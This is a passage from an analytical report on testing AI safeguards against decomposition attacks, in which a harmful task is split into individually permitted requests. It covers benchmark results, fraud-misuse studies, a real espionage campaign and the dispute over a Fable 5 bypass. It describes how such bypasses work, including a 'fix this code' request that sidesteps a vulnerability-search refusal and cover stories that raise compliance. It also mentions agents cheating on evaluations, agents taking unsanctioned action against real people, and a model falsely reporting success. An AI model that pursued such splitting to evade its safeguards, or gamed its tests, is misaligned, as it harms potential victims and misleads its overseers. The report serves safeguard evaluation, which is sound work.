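| GLM-5.3 | 2.8 | 89.7 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 93.7 | 48.2 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 96.4 | 42.7 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7 | 23.9 | 32.0 | 1.8 |

Claude Opus 5 completed more than two in five harmful tasks when it received them in pieces. When it received the same tasks whole, it refused 96.4% and completed none, so a developer who tested only whole tasks might reasonably conclude that the safeguards work.

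GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are the newest models in any of these experiments, yet surprisingly they completed fewer split tasks than smaller, older models from the same families. They refused more often, but that explains only part of the difference. Opus 5 refused 14.6% of the split tasks and failed at another 42.7% without refusing, compared with about 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the transcripts and attribute these failures to overthinking. Because they count only explicit refusals, some of the failures may instead be cases where a model stalled because something looked wrong, which would be a kind of safeguard. Each of the larger models ran only once, but repeated runs of GPT-5-mini and Haiku varied by about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 or more.

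Scoring the end state also catches mistakes that a reader of the replies would miss. In one task, GPT-5-mini had to get a piece of information from one employee to approach the next. It misread a reply, passed the wrong value along, and reported success at every later step. An inspection of the end state found none of the required changes. Counting completed steps would also be misleading, though less so, since Opus 5 passed 61.9% of all checkpoints but finished only 42.7% of the tasks. The completion rates could be too low, however, because a real attacker would probably have noticed some of these errors and tried again, which the fixed sequence of requests did not allow.

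The harder problem is choosing a baseline for measuring uplift. Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It completed none of them, even though it never refused, and they take this as proof that the tasks are beyond a weak unguarded model. Measured against Llama, everything an attacker achieves with Opus 5 counts as uplift. But attackers in 2026 have better alternatives, including GLM-5.3, which anyone with the hardware can download. In the table, GLM-5.3 completed 53.0% of the split tasks, more than either Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who already had GLM-5.3 would gain nothing overall by switching to either, though they might gain on particular tasks that GLM-5.3 gets wrong. Switching to GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5-mini would still add between 11 and 15 percentage points.

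Some newer tests partly score a combined result. Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, found that four models gave harmful answers to 8 of 816 requests in an ordinary chat, and to all 816 when the same requests came up during a longer programming job. Two experts confirmed all 816 harmful answers, but they judged each one separately. The experiment therefore shows that refusals in chat are a poor guide to how a coding agent behaves, but not that anyone could build something from the answers.

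*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes a test that grades the combined answers for 600 harmful aims in 12 domains. For each aim, two models answer the same five neutral questions, and four AI judges, who do not know which model is which, choose the combined answer that would be of more practical help. Because the judges only compare answers, the test doesn't have to define an adequate one. It can rank models, but even the model ranked most helpful might give an attacker nothing usable.

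### Willing to help, but not much help

The AI Security Institute's study of fraud, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), tested fourteen models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. Mai, Gausen and colleagues divided each crime into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and wrote two questions for each stage. Law enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios. Each set of twelve questions had two versions, one in which the user admits to planning a crime and one in which the user gives a respectable reason, such as research for a security presentation. The experiment did not measure whether splitting a request gets more out of a model, although the abstract says that splitting does, and the study is sometimes cited as evidence for this.

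Both versions split the scam in the same way, so the difference between their results shows the effect of the cover story. Measuring the effect of splitting would have required a third version in which the user asks for the whole scam at once.

The cover story made models more willing to help. An AI judge graded each reply from 1 to 6 on how ready it was to use, and separately on how much it offered beyond a basic web search. The cover story raised the grade for readiness by an average of 0.86 points and the grade for added information by 1.20. The effect was largest for identity theft, where the questions were more technical and models refused almost everything when the user admitted to a crime.

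Yet across both versions, 88.5% of replies scored 1 or 2 for readiness, meaning they were refusals or generic information. Only 5.6% reached 4, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately. That is an average of about 0.7 such replies per twelve-question conversation.

Mai and colleagues' judge saw the earlier conversation, however, but scored one reply at a time rather than a finished scam. An average over replies does not show whether any single conversation covered all six stages. Fraud also may not need all six. A particular criminal might lack only a persuasive first message, in which case one usable reply in twelve is enough. The team fixed the questions in advance, so nobody followed up on a promising answer, and it tried only simple jailbreaks. The team presents the result as applying to low-effort attempts, and it supports no broader claim.

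More basically, a guarded model might add little to a fraud because the fraudster can download a model that gives more usable replies. When the user gave a respectable reason for the request, an "uncensored" Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on a decent laptop, gave the most ready-to-use replies, with an average grade of 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.45. If the Llama model is the baseline, the average uplift from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this measure is negative.

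This also helps to explain why the biology results differ so much. Brown and colleagues threw out every question that a weak model could handle, which left the small set of tasks on which a guarded model could make a difference. Mai and colleagues chose crimes for their prevalence and impact, and people can usually commit common crimes without much expert help.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

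Real attackers do spread their requests out. Brown and colleagues cite the man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, killing one person and injuring seven. According to the press reports they quote, he asked ChatGPT factual questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than how to build a bomb. Police described it as the first case on US soil of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device. Under a rule based only on whether the attacker got answers to his questions, the safeguards failed completely. It is much less clear that ChatGPT gave him any uplift, because a search engine would also have answered the fireworks question.

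The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, is closer to what the experiments simulate. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attempt intrusions into computer systems. According to Kothamasu and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's report, the attackers split the operation into phases and subtasks and ran these over many interactions. Brown and colleagues add that each request looked plausible when the model evaluated it alone, and that the attackers kept context between sessions, much as the agents in DecompBench start each request with the workplace as the last one left it.

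No one has rerun the campaign with a weaker model, so we don't know how much the model used helped the attackers. Anthropic responded in part by identifying and banning the accounts involved, which suggests that the pattern was visible to someone looking at more than one request. But Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic did not specify how the attackers split their activity across identities. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a single account's history would have revealed the operation or whether Anthropic had to connect several accounts.

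## Is it a safeguard failure if every single answer was allowed?

In the nine-step example, the attacker finished the task using 36 answers that the developer wanted its system to give. The developer could check each one against its usage policy, find no violation, and conclude that the safeguards had worked. That conclusion is disputed, and in June 2026 a major model went offline because of a related dispute between Anthropic and the US government.

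### Reasons not to count it

One argument is that nothing malfunctioned, because the developer trained its model and filters to follow its policy and they did. On this view, counting a permitted answer as an error gives engineers no fault to correct. This is a fair defence of the filters, but the policy may have been bad, or the developer may have needed another safeguard that checked several answers together.

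Another argument is that the attacker could have found the information elsewhere. If so, the model made no difference, but the same is true of a jailbreak that only gets a model to recite a textbook. Anthropic illustrates its draft severity scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when supposedly no other tool could, would have been serious. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would not help an attacker today. But the comparison with other sources has to cover the whole task, because a beginner may be unable to assemble forty facts even if they are all in a library.

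The developer may also be unable to fix the problem without refusing honest users. That is a good reason not to demand a perfect score, but a weaker reason to leave the result out, because the company can still use the result to decide who gets access to the model and to warn people outside the company.

Suppliers and network defenders may be better placed to stop the harm. Someone with complete instructions for a weapon still needs materials, and a supplier can refuse to sell them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, thinks governments should focus on making computer systems harder to attack instead of policing models. So testers should not claim that a completed pathway would have led to harm. But suppliers and defenders need to know what attackers can now do, and they won't find out from a test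 that records no failure.

### Reasons to count it

Developers build safeguards to keep people from causing serious harm, and a usage policy is their best guess about which answers would help someone cause it. If an attacker gets everything they need from permitted answers, either the guess was wrong or judging each answer on its own was not enough.

Glukhov and colleagues, who measured how much an attacker learns from innocent answers, argue that knowledge is compositional, meaning that people can work out a forbidden fact from permitted ones. They compare this with an old mistake in data privacy. Organisations removed names and other identifiers from their records and assumed this made people anonymous. Researchers then found that some combinations of ordinary attributes were unique, so anyone with a little background information could identify a person, even though no single attribute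 was enough. Privacy researchers responded with differential privacy, which adds noise to data or answers to limit what anyone can learn about one individual.

Glukhov and colleagues also warn that resistance to jailbreaks gives "a false sense of safety." As filters improve, attackers have more reason to ask permitted questions instead of attacking directly. A per-query score can then improve partly because attackers have switched to a method it doesn't measure. How much this matters depends on how many attackers can split a task competently, which is hard to estimate. But Brown and colleagues found that decomposition worked better than jailbreaks against GPT-5, so a test that leaves it out could miss the easiest way through a well-guarded system.

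### What it would cost to prevent inference

Glukhov and colleagues prove that protection against this kind of attacker makes a model less useful to everyone else. They set a limit, ε, on how much an answer may be expected to leak, whatever the attacker asks. In the simplest method they describe, the system gives its real answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing, where

t = ε ÷ (the most that any one answer could leak)

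or 1 if that ratio is more than 1. If the answers don't depend on one another, k of them leak at most k × ε in total, so a developer who expects more questions has to allow less leakage from each.

Suppose the developer wants to keep the total below 1 over 40 questions, and the most revealing answer would leak 0.5. Then ε is 1 ÷ 40, or 0.025, and t is 0.025 ÷ 0.5, or 5%. The system would answer one question in twenty, even for honest users, because the method treats everyone alike.

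Few people would pay for such a system, and Glukhov and colleagues offer the method only as an illustration. They also prove that under any method that keeps to the limit, honest users can still learn a lot, but only if what they want to know differs enough from what the attacker wants to know. A vaccine researcher could therefore lose far more useful information than a novelist, who might lose none.

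The calculation for many questions also assumes that the system treats each conversation separately. A developer that can connect conversations could answer freely until a pattern appeared, which might burden honest users much less. The original problem would return if an attacker used enough separate accounts.

Zero leakage is therefore the wrong target for a pass rule. As ε approaches zero, so does t, and the system answers nothing. A workable rule has to state how much help is tolerable for an attacker with a given level of knowledge and number of requests. It also has to limit how many honest requests the system may refuse, or a developer could pass by blocking everything. Some completed pathways will fall within the tolerance. The developer should say in advance which ones it would accept, because after the test it will be tempted to call any failure acceptable.

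### Three findings with different remedies

When an attacker completes the whole harmful task, the cause may be a filter that missed a forbidden request, a policy that allows requests it should forbid, or a failure to notice a pattern across requests. One campaign can involve all three, and testers have to read the log to find out which occurred.

If the log contains an answer that the written policy forbids, a filter failed to block it. Engineers can train the filter on that request and others like it. Honest users should lose little, since the developer never meant to allow such requests. The retrained filter may also block some harmless ones, though.

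If a permitted answer gave the attacker a large share of the help and few honest users need that answer, the policy line is in the wrong place and should be moved. Placing the line can be hard. Anthropic, for example, tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, but thinks it is beneficial to let the model find and fix those that many models can. The right place for this line depends on what competitors' models can do, so Anthropic will have to keep moving it.

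Developers also change which requests they allow in order to help honest users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company's biology filters now block far fewer harmless requests than they did at launch. A per-query test that scores answers against the current policy can't show whether such a change is safe, because answering a request no longer counts as an error once the policy permits it.

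Sometimes the policy is right to allow every answer, but anyone who read the answers together would have recognised the purpose. The developer then needs to look across conversations and ban the account, which still lets everyone else ask the questions. Banks similarly look for customers who split a large cash deposit into small ones to stay below a reporting threshold. This monitoring requires records, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. In a statement reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the company says this requirement is costly but helps it investigate jailbreaks.

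In the nine-step example, the four refusals should have prompted a closer look if the attacker used a single account. If there had been no refusals, even a specialist who read the other 36 exchanges might have taken the attacker for a diligent student, and it would be unreasonable to expect a monitoring system to do better. The developer would then have to change what the policy allows, restrict who can use the model, or accept the risk.

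If a safeguard misses a harmful pattern across several requests, but the developer thinks it should have blocked one of them individually, the developer will train its filters to block ordinary questions. Honest users will find the model less useful, and the attacker may only have to reword the questions.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The bypass that led the US government to impose export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 began with a request that almost any programmer might make. The most direct account is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. It was written by the company's chief executive, Katie Moussouris, who read the Amazon researchers' report at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed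 to fix it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need to find, fix and test flaws every day. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. The request was harmless, but the user learned what a search for vulnerabilities would have revealed, and Fable 5's filters often block such searches.

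None of this amounts to a completed attack. Kahn reports that the technique did not unlock the underlying model's most powerful ability, finding several vulnerabilities and chaining them together. In a statement in IT-Online, Anthropic said nobody had shown it a bypass that led to a harmful result. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic disputes a separate claim that someone defeated Fable 5's safeguards, partly by splitting up sensitive requests.

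The government still moved quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 12 June officials demanded that Anthropic fix it or withdraw the models, and that evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic shut off access for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

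Anthropic first described the finding as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". By the time the controls ended, it had classed the finding as minor, meaning that it only gave access to things the company blocks out of caution and considers very unlikely to be harmful. Officials called it a national security threat. One told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that other models did not pose this kind of threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, the less restricted version of the same model. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated.

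The policy Anthropic published afterwards suggests that most of the work in the report was permitted and that the safeguards may have missed one request. Under this policy, fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities is a benign use, but Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits because attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a security fix. The exploit code Fable 5 wrote therefore looks like a request the safeguards missed, though not an important one if other models could write it just as well. Allowing the fix and blocking the exploit is a sensible way to interrupt an attack, provided the attacker can't easily get the exploit somewhere else.

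Moussouris predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's new filter stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the company admits it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that some users complained of blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding after Fable 5 returned. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker who triggers the filter may lose very little.

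Anthropic's public case relied partly on the bypass being narrow, but its stronger argument was that other models could do the same things. A bypass that revealed a single unknown flaw in hospital software would be just as narrow and far more serious. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends judging jailbreaks by three measures in addition to universality: how long an interaction the jailbreak works for, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique.

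CNAS also shows that the absence of a universal jailbreak may prove little. It reports, citing Fable 5's model card, that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic still said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it evidently did not count this one as universal.

The episode is weaker evidence of how governments judge narrow bypasses because officials had other reasons to act. Axios's sources said in *They screwed us* (2026) that the administration had threatened export controls weeks earlier over a foreign company's access to Mythos. They also blamed poor communication and personal friction. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for controls before Fable 5 came out.

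On 26 June, two weeks after the models went offline, CNAS still considered the severity of the bypass contested. Anthropic's comparison, published four days later, covers the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It does not measure whether an attacker using the bypass would get closer to a working intrusion with Fable 5 than with another model.

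## How should the pathway be defined as a task?

Testers must decide who the attacker is, what counts as finishing, and what the attacker may use before they can score a pathway. In its principles for safeguard evaluation, the AI Security Institute recommends that, before gathering evidence, developers state what their safeguards must achieve. For example, a developer can turn a usage rule against malicious cyberattacks into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. The institute also recommends naming the threat actors and any assumptions.

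Without those additions the requirement is untestable, because no system could prevent every cyberattack by anyone. The developer might instead require that a person with no security training, who has one paid account, any downloadable model and four weeks, must not get enough help to take over a small company's network. Every phrase in that requirement affects the result, so the developer should settle the wording before the test.

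### The attacker and the outcome

The choice of attacker determines which steps are hard. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, said in October 2026 that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state with a bioweapons programme. Such a state has its own experts and may not need the model, so a test that assumed this attacker would reveal little about the safeguards.

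To measure how much a reply helps an attacker, the tester needs to know what that attacker can do alone. Describing the attacker in the prompts isn't enough. Mai and colleagues wrote their fraud questions for three kinds of criminal: a lone person with few technical skills, a lone person with programming or security knowledge, and an organised technical group. The kind of criminal made little difference to how usable the replies were. On the scale of their statistical analysis, the largest and smallest effects were 0.35 apart, compared with 4.82 for the choice of AI model. But the judge used the same grading scale whoever was asking, even though a reply that tells a programmer nothing new might give a beginner the one thing they lacked.

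The outcome should be something that people have reason to attempt and that would do real damage. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that measuring a model's capabilities is not enough to assess risk, which also depends on whether attackers would adopt the model and what they could do with it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends basing threat models on past bioterrorism attempts and on what new technology makes possible. Past attempts alone would be a poor guide because they leave out attacks that used to be too difficult, and AI might change those most.

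The outcome also has to be narrow enough to check. A tester can establish whether someone took over a particular network, but not whether they became "capable of cybercrime". But safeguards that hold on one pathway may fail on another, so a developer needs to test several.

### Dividing the pathway into steps

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early test that divided the pathway into stages. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote one research task for each of five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Half of the 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students. Within each group, half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use GPT-4.

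GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and neither difference was statistically significant. The experts had a helpful-only version of GPT-4, which answers dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. So the experts may have gained more because of their training or because their model had no safeguards.

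Dividing the process into stages let the specialists write an answer key for each task and let OpenAI see where the model helped. But OpenAI could not observe anyone completing a pathway. To keep participants from learning how to make a weapon, the designers based each stage on a different process and a different biological agent, so even five perfect answers would not have described a single pathway. Participants also did the tasks in random order and never had to use the result of one stage in the next.

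Within each task, the graders did treat the steps as a chain. Someone who missed a basic step got no accuracy points for more advanced ones, because the mistake would have made them fail anyway. The same reasoning applies between stages. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of five independent stages:

chance of finishing = 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

If a model modestly raises the chance of success at every stage, to 60%, the chance of finishing more than doubles, to 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Suppose another model raises the chance to 100% at four stages but leaves it at zero at the fifth. The average across stages is 80%, which looks much more dangerous than 60%, but the attacker never finishes.

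The stages of a real pathway are not independent, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. *ABC-Bench* recommends tasks that match individual steps of a pathway, so that testers can combine the results into an estimate for the whole. Testing steps separately takes fewer resources than running the whole pathway, but it can't show whether an attacker would notice an early mistake and recover. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI agents for biology, found no biosafety benchmark that combined a model of the whole misuse process with scoring for escalating danger and a breakdown of the agent's work.

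### Keeping the steps that matter

The score should count only the steps for which the attacker has no good alternative to the model. Brown and colleagues applied a similar rule when they dropped the questions that weak models could answer. The tester can ask people who resemble the attacker to try every step with the tools already available, then use a helpful-only model to retry the steps they failed. The safeguards need to protect the steps that people can do only with the model's help. If people fail a step both times, the model cannot help them complete the pathway, and a failed attack would not show whether the safeguards work.

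In the nine-step example, this rule removes three steps from the score. They should stay in the task, because the attacker may still ask about them, and those requests could help a monitoring system recognise the campaign.

Which steps remain depends heavily on the baseline. In 2024, OpenAI compared GPT-4 with the internet and found that a quick search already turned up step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares its model, Beam, with Kimi K3, which anyone can download and which is now the more relevant baseline. Guerra says her team at RAND found that downloadable models were quite comparable to the leading ones, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. As downloadable models improve, fewer steps will count toward the score, so testers will have to keep remeasuring the baseline.

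A good alternative also has to be reasonably fast. Clymer and colleagues start their risk estimate with how long it would take to cause the harm without the AI system and how willing people are to spend that time. If a beginner could learn a step from six months of reading, and a model reduces that to a weekend, the step belongs in the score even though the beginner could have learned it alone.

### A written plan or a hidden list

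The simplest end state is a written plan. In the Beam trial, 20 people played novice attackers and wrote plans for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. Those who used Kimi K3 scored 6.6 on average, compared with 0.4 for those who used Beam, but there was a large outlier and the difference was not statistically significant. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Twenty people are too few to establish that, unless even 6.6 was very low on the grading scale.

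Asking attackers for a plan shows whether they can combine the pieces of the task, and leaves them free to find a route the tester had not thought of. But a good plan is itself dangerous, and experts have to judge whether it would work. The marking scheme can also be dangerous, so Beam's testers designed theirs to avoid revealing hazardous information.

Alternatively, the tester can write a question for each step that counts and ask the attacker these questions only at the end. This differs from a bounty's list of forbidden questions because every question belongs to the same pathway, and because the attacker has to work out what to ask the model. The answers are easier to grade consistently than a plan, but they are less reliable evidence of completion, since an attacker could answer every question correctly with methods that don't work together. An attacker who finds a route that avoids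 a step might also fail the question about it.

A tester could also combine the two, by asking for a short plan and then questioning its author about the difficult steps.

### A result in a simulated environment

For cyberattacks, a program can check the end state. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

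The institute records partial progress by counting completed steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so the seven failures averaged about 18. The average of 22 describes neither group well, so a tester should also report how many attempts finished and where the others stopped.

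Measuring partial progress is still useful because it can show that a model is getting close before it first succeeds. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts. Partial progress can also be harmful, since an intruder who gets halfway may already have reached data worth stealing. The tester should decide before the test which intermediate results count as harm.

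"The Last Ones" measures capability, so the institute told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. If a tester ran the same simulation to evaluate safeguards, a blunt instruction to attack might end the attempt at the first step. Someone would have to play the attacker and decide how to word and divide the requests. The tester would also have to log every refusal, block and ban.

A step could then fail either because the model could not do it or because a safeguard intervened. The tester could distinguish these causes by giving the same attacker a helpful-only model. If that attacker completed the task in six of ten attempts with the helpful-only model and one of ten with the guarded one, the safeguards would probably explain most of the difference, though ten attempts each would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the attacker never completed the task with either model, the test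 would provide little evidence about whether the safeguards can prevent completion.

The simulation also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute plans to add both, but they are part of the victim's defences, so they would make the attack more realistic without testing the developer's safeguards.

Even when a program can check the end state, someone needs to read the logs as well, because an agent that obtains the proof of success through a flaw in the test has not taken over the network. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations (*Updates on AISI's work*). The simulation also has to be sealed off, because in another evaluation that year the institute found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

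| End state | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Whether the attacker can put the pieces together | Dangerous to produce and difficult to judge |
| Answers to a hidden list of questions | Whether the attacker learned what each step requires | The answers may not work together |
| Result in a simulated environment | Whether the attack worked in the simulation | The simulation may be easier than the real target |

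### Harmless stand-ins

Because it would be unethical to ask red teamers to make a biological weapon, testers can instead ask them to complete a harmless project that needs similar skills. This lets the red teamers do real laboratory work and makes it safer to involve outsiders and publish the results.

However, safeguards may not react to a harmless stand-in as they would to the dangerous task. A filter trained to recognise dangerous biology should let someone work on a harmless organism, so a red teamer who finishes the project has shown that the model can help with that kind of work, but not that any safeguard failed. A failed attempt is more informative, because people who can't complete the harmless version with the model's full cooperation would probably also fail at a dangerous version of similar difficulty.

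One remedy is for the developer to train a copy of its filters to block the harmless stand-in project, and for red teamers to try to complete it anyway. This would show whether that kind of filter can stop a divided task, though the public product's filters might do better or worse on the real subject. A tester could also send requests from the real pathway to the public product's safeguards and record only whether they got through. That would test the public product's filters without showing red teamers dangerous answers, but nobody could use one answer to plan the next request.

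*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) can be used to measure the mismatch. It contains 61 routine biology tasks, each tied to published research, and 46 red-team tasks. If a system accepts the routine tasks and refuses the red-team tasks, its safeguards distinguish correctly between them, but its performance on a harmless stand-in would then be weak evidence of how it handles the real task.

*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) instead gives agents genuinely hazardous biological design tasks and checks their answers against existing experimental data, so nobody has to make what the agents design. This removes the mismatch, but testers can include only tasks for which good data already exist, and they have to protect whatever the agents produce.

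Stand-ins cause fewer problems in cybersecurity because an attacker can use the same commands on a simulated network as on a real one, so the filters process similar material. The model may still detect that it is in a test. In one of the AI Security Institute's experiments, an agent in an isolated environment identified the institute by name despite initial countermeasures. A model might be more likely to attack a target it has identified as fake.

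### Time, accounts and helpers

For security reasons, OpenAI limited participants in its 2024 study to five-hour sessions. They worked alone, and GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools. Only two of the 100 participants ran out of time, so the limit probably mattered little for those tasks. A time limit would matter for a whole pathway, and OpenAI acknowledges that malicious actors are unlikely to face such constraints.

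When the attacker uses an AI agent, the allowance also includes computation, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that larger token budgets substantially improved results on several benchmarks, including in cybersecurity. In the institute's tests of "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A safeguard could therefore seem effective only because the tester's token budget ran out.

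McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets instead of at a single one. For safeguards, a tester could plot the share of campaigns that completed the whole task against the hours or tokens used. The low end of the curve would describe casual attackers and the high end well-funded ones.

Feedback is also part of what the attacker is allowed. On "The Last Ones", the model learned whether it had finished but got no score for partial progress. A real intruder gets feedback from the network, such as whether a stolen password works. Someone planning a weapon from text has no comparable check, so telling red teamers which answers are correct gives them help that a real attacker would lack.

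The number of accounts should match what the chosen attacker could plausibly obtain, given the developer's identity checks. The rules should also specify whether the attacker may open a new account after a ban. Otherwise, one tester could end the campaign at a ban while another lets it continue.

If the rules allow a helper model, like the one that split the questions for Brown and colleagues, the tester has to include it in the baseline too. Otherwise, the measured uplift will include work the guarded model never did.

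### Who should know the steps

Giving red teamers the list of steps saves time and focuses the test on the safeguards. This suits a test that simulates an attacker with expertise or a good helper model, but it would overstate the danger from a beginner working alone. In OpenAI's study, experts asked GPT-4 more detailed questions than students did, which suggests that knowledge affects how people use a model as well as what they need from it. A tester with enough money could give the steps to half the red teamers and compare the two groups. If only the informed group finishes, planning is the main obstacle for beginners, and a model that plans better could remove that protection.

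A tester who publishes the pathway creates a different problem, because the developer can then train its filters on those particular steps. The score will improve, but an attacker who takes a slightly different route may do as well as before. A developer could do this without intending to cheat, since engineers naturally fix the failures they can see.

A partial solution is to publish the method and keep the scored pathways secret. Mai and colleagues withheld their prompts and detailed grading rubrics but offer them to verified researchers on request, and OpenAI did not release its list of tasks. But secrecy makes the results harder to check, and a developer that runs its own test will still know the steps. The AI Security Institute recommends using third parties to gather evidence or assess it. An outside organisation could hold several pathways, show the developer one after each test, and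 replace it before the next one.

### How far text is from harm

Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step towards a biological attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon, and release it. She says the end-to-end risk is "really hard to test", so researchers rely on what she calls snapshots of where a model could help.

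OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from its 2024 study. Dangerous information was easier to find online than its researchers had expected, yet bioterrorism remained rare, so they inferred that the main obstacles were more likely to be laboratory access and practical expertise. When OpenAI later began working with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the laboratory noted that the earlier experiments had focused on written tasks.

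If red teamers complete a biological pathway in text, the tester can conclude only that the safeguards failed to withhold the information the attacker needed. The gap between text and harm is smaller for fraud, where writing a convincing message may be most of the task. However, Mai and colleagues point out that much AI-related fraud uses fake images and video, which their test did not cover. The gap can be smallest for cyberattacks, because an agent with network access can carry out the attack itself. Even there, the institute's results apply to small, undefended networks that the attacker has already entered.

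## How should the assembled result be graded?

The attacker in the nine-step example finished with 36 answers that had to work together as one set of instructions. If a grader marks the answers separately and adds up the marks, the total can be high even though the instructions would fail. Errors compound across answers as they do across the stages of a pathway. If six answers each have an independent 90% chance of being right, all six will be right only 53% of the time.

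Answers that are each correct can also fail when combined. Someone who asks for a bread recipe in pieces might get the proportions from a sourdough recipe and the rising time from one that uses dried yeast. Both answers are accurate, but the loaf won't rise properly. An experienced baker would notice the mismatch, but a beginner wouldn't until the bread was baked. The grade therefore has to reflect whether the steps are correct and fit together, and whether this particular attacker could use them.

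### Matching details against an unguarded model

Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 graded answers by the details they contained. Participants tried to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. For each question, Anthropic built a rubric from details that recurred in a helpful-only model's answers, such as a temperature or a type of procedure. An automated grader compared each submission with the helpful-only model's answer and told the participant whether it passed.

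According to Anthropic's announcement of the results, participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge over seven days. Of the 339 people who passed the first question, four passed all eight, finishing on the last two days. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Even after passing seven questions, participants needed at least three hours of active work to pass the last.

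The table shows the average score of the jailbroken answers that passed, the pass mark, and the average score of the helpful-only model.

| Question | Passing jailbroken answers | Pass mark | Helpful-only model | Pass mark as a share of the helpful-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 59% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 91% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 65% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6 | 8.25 | 73% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 58% |
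| 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 42% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 62% |
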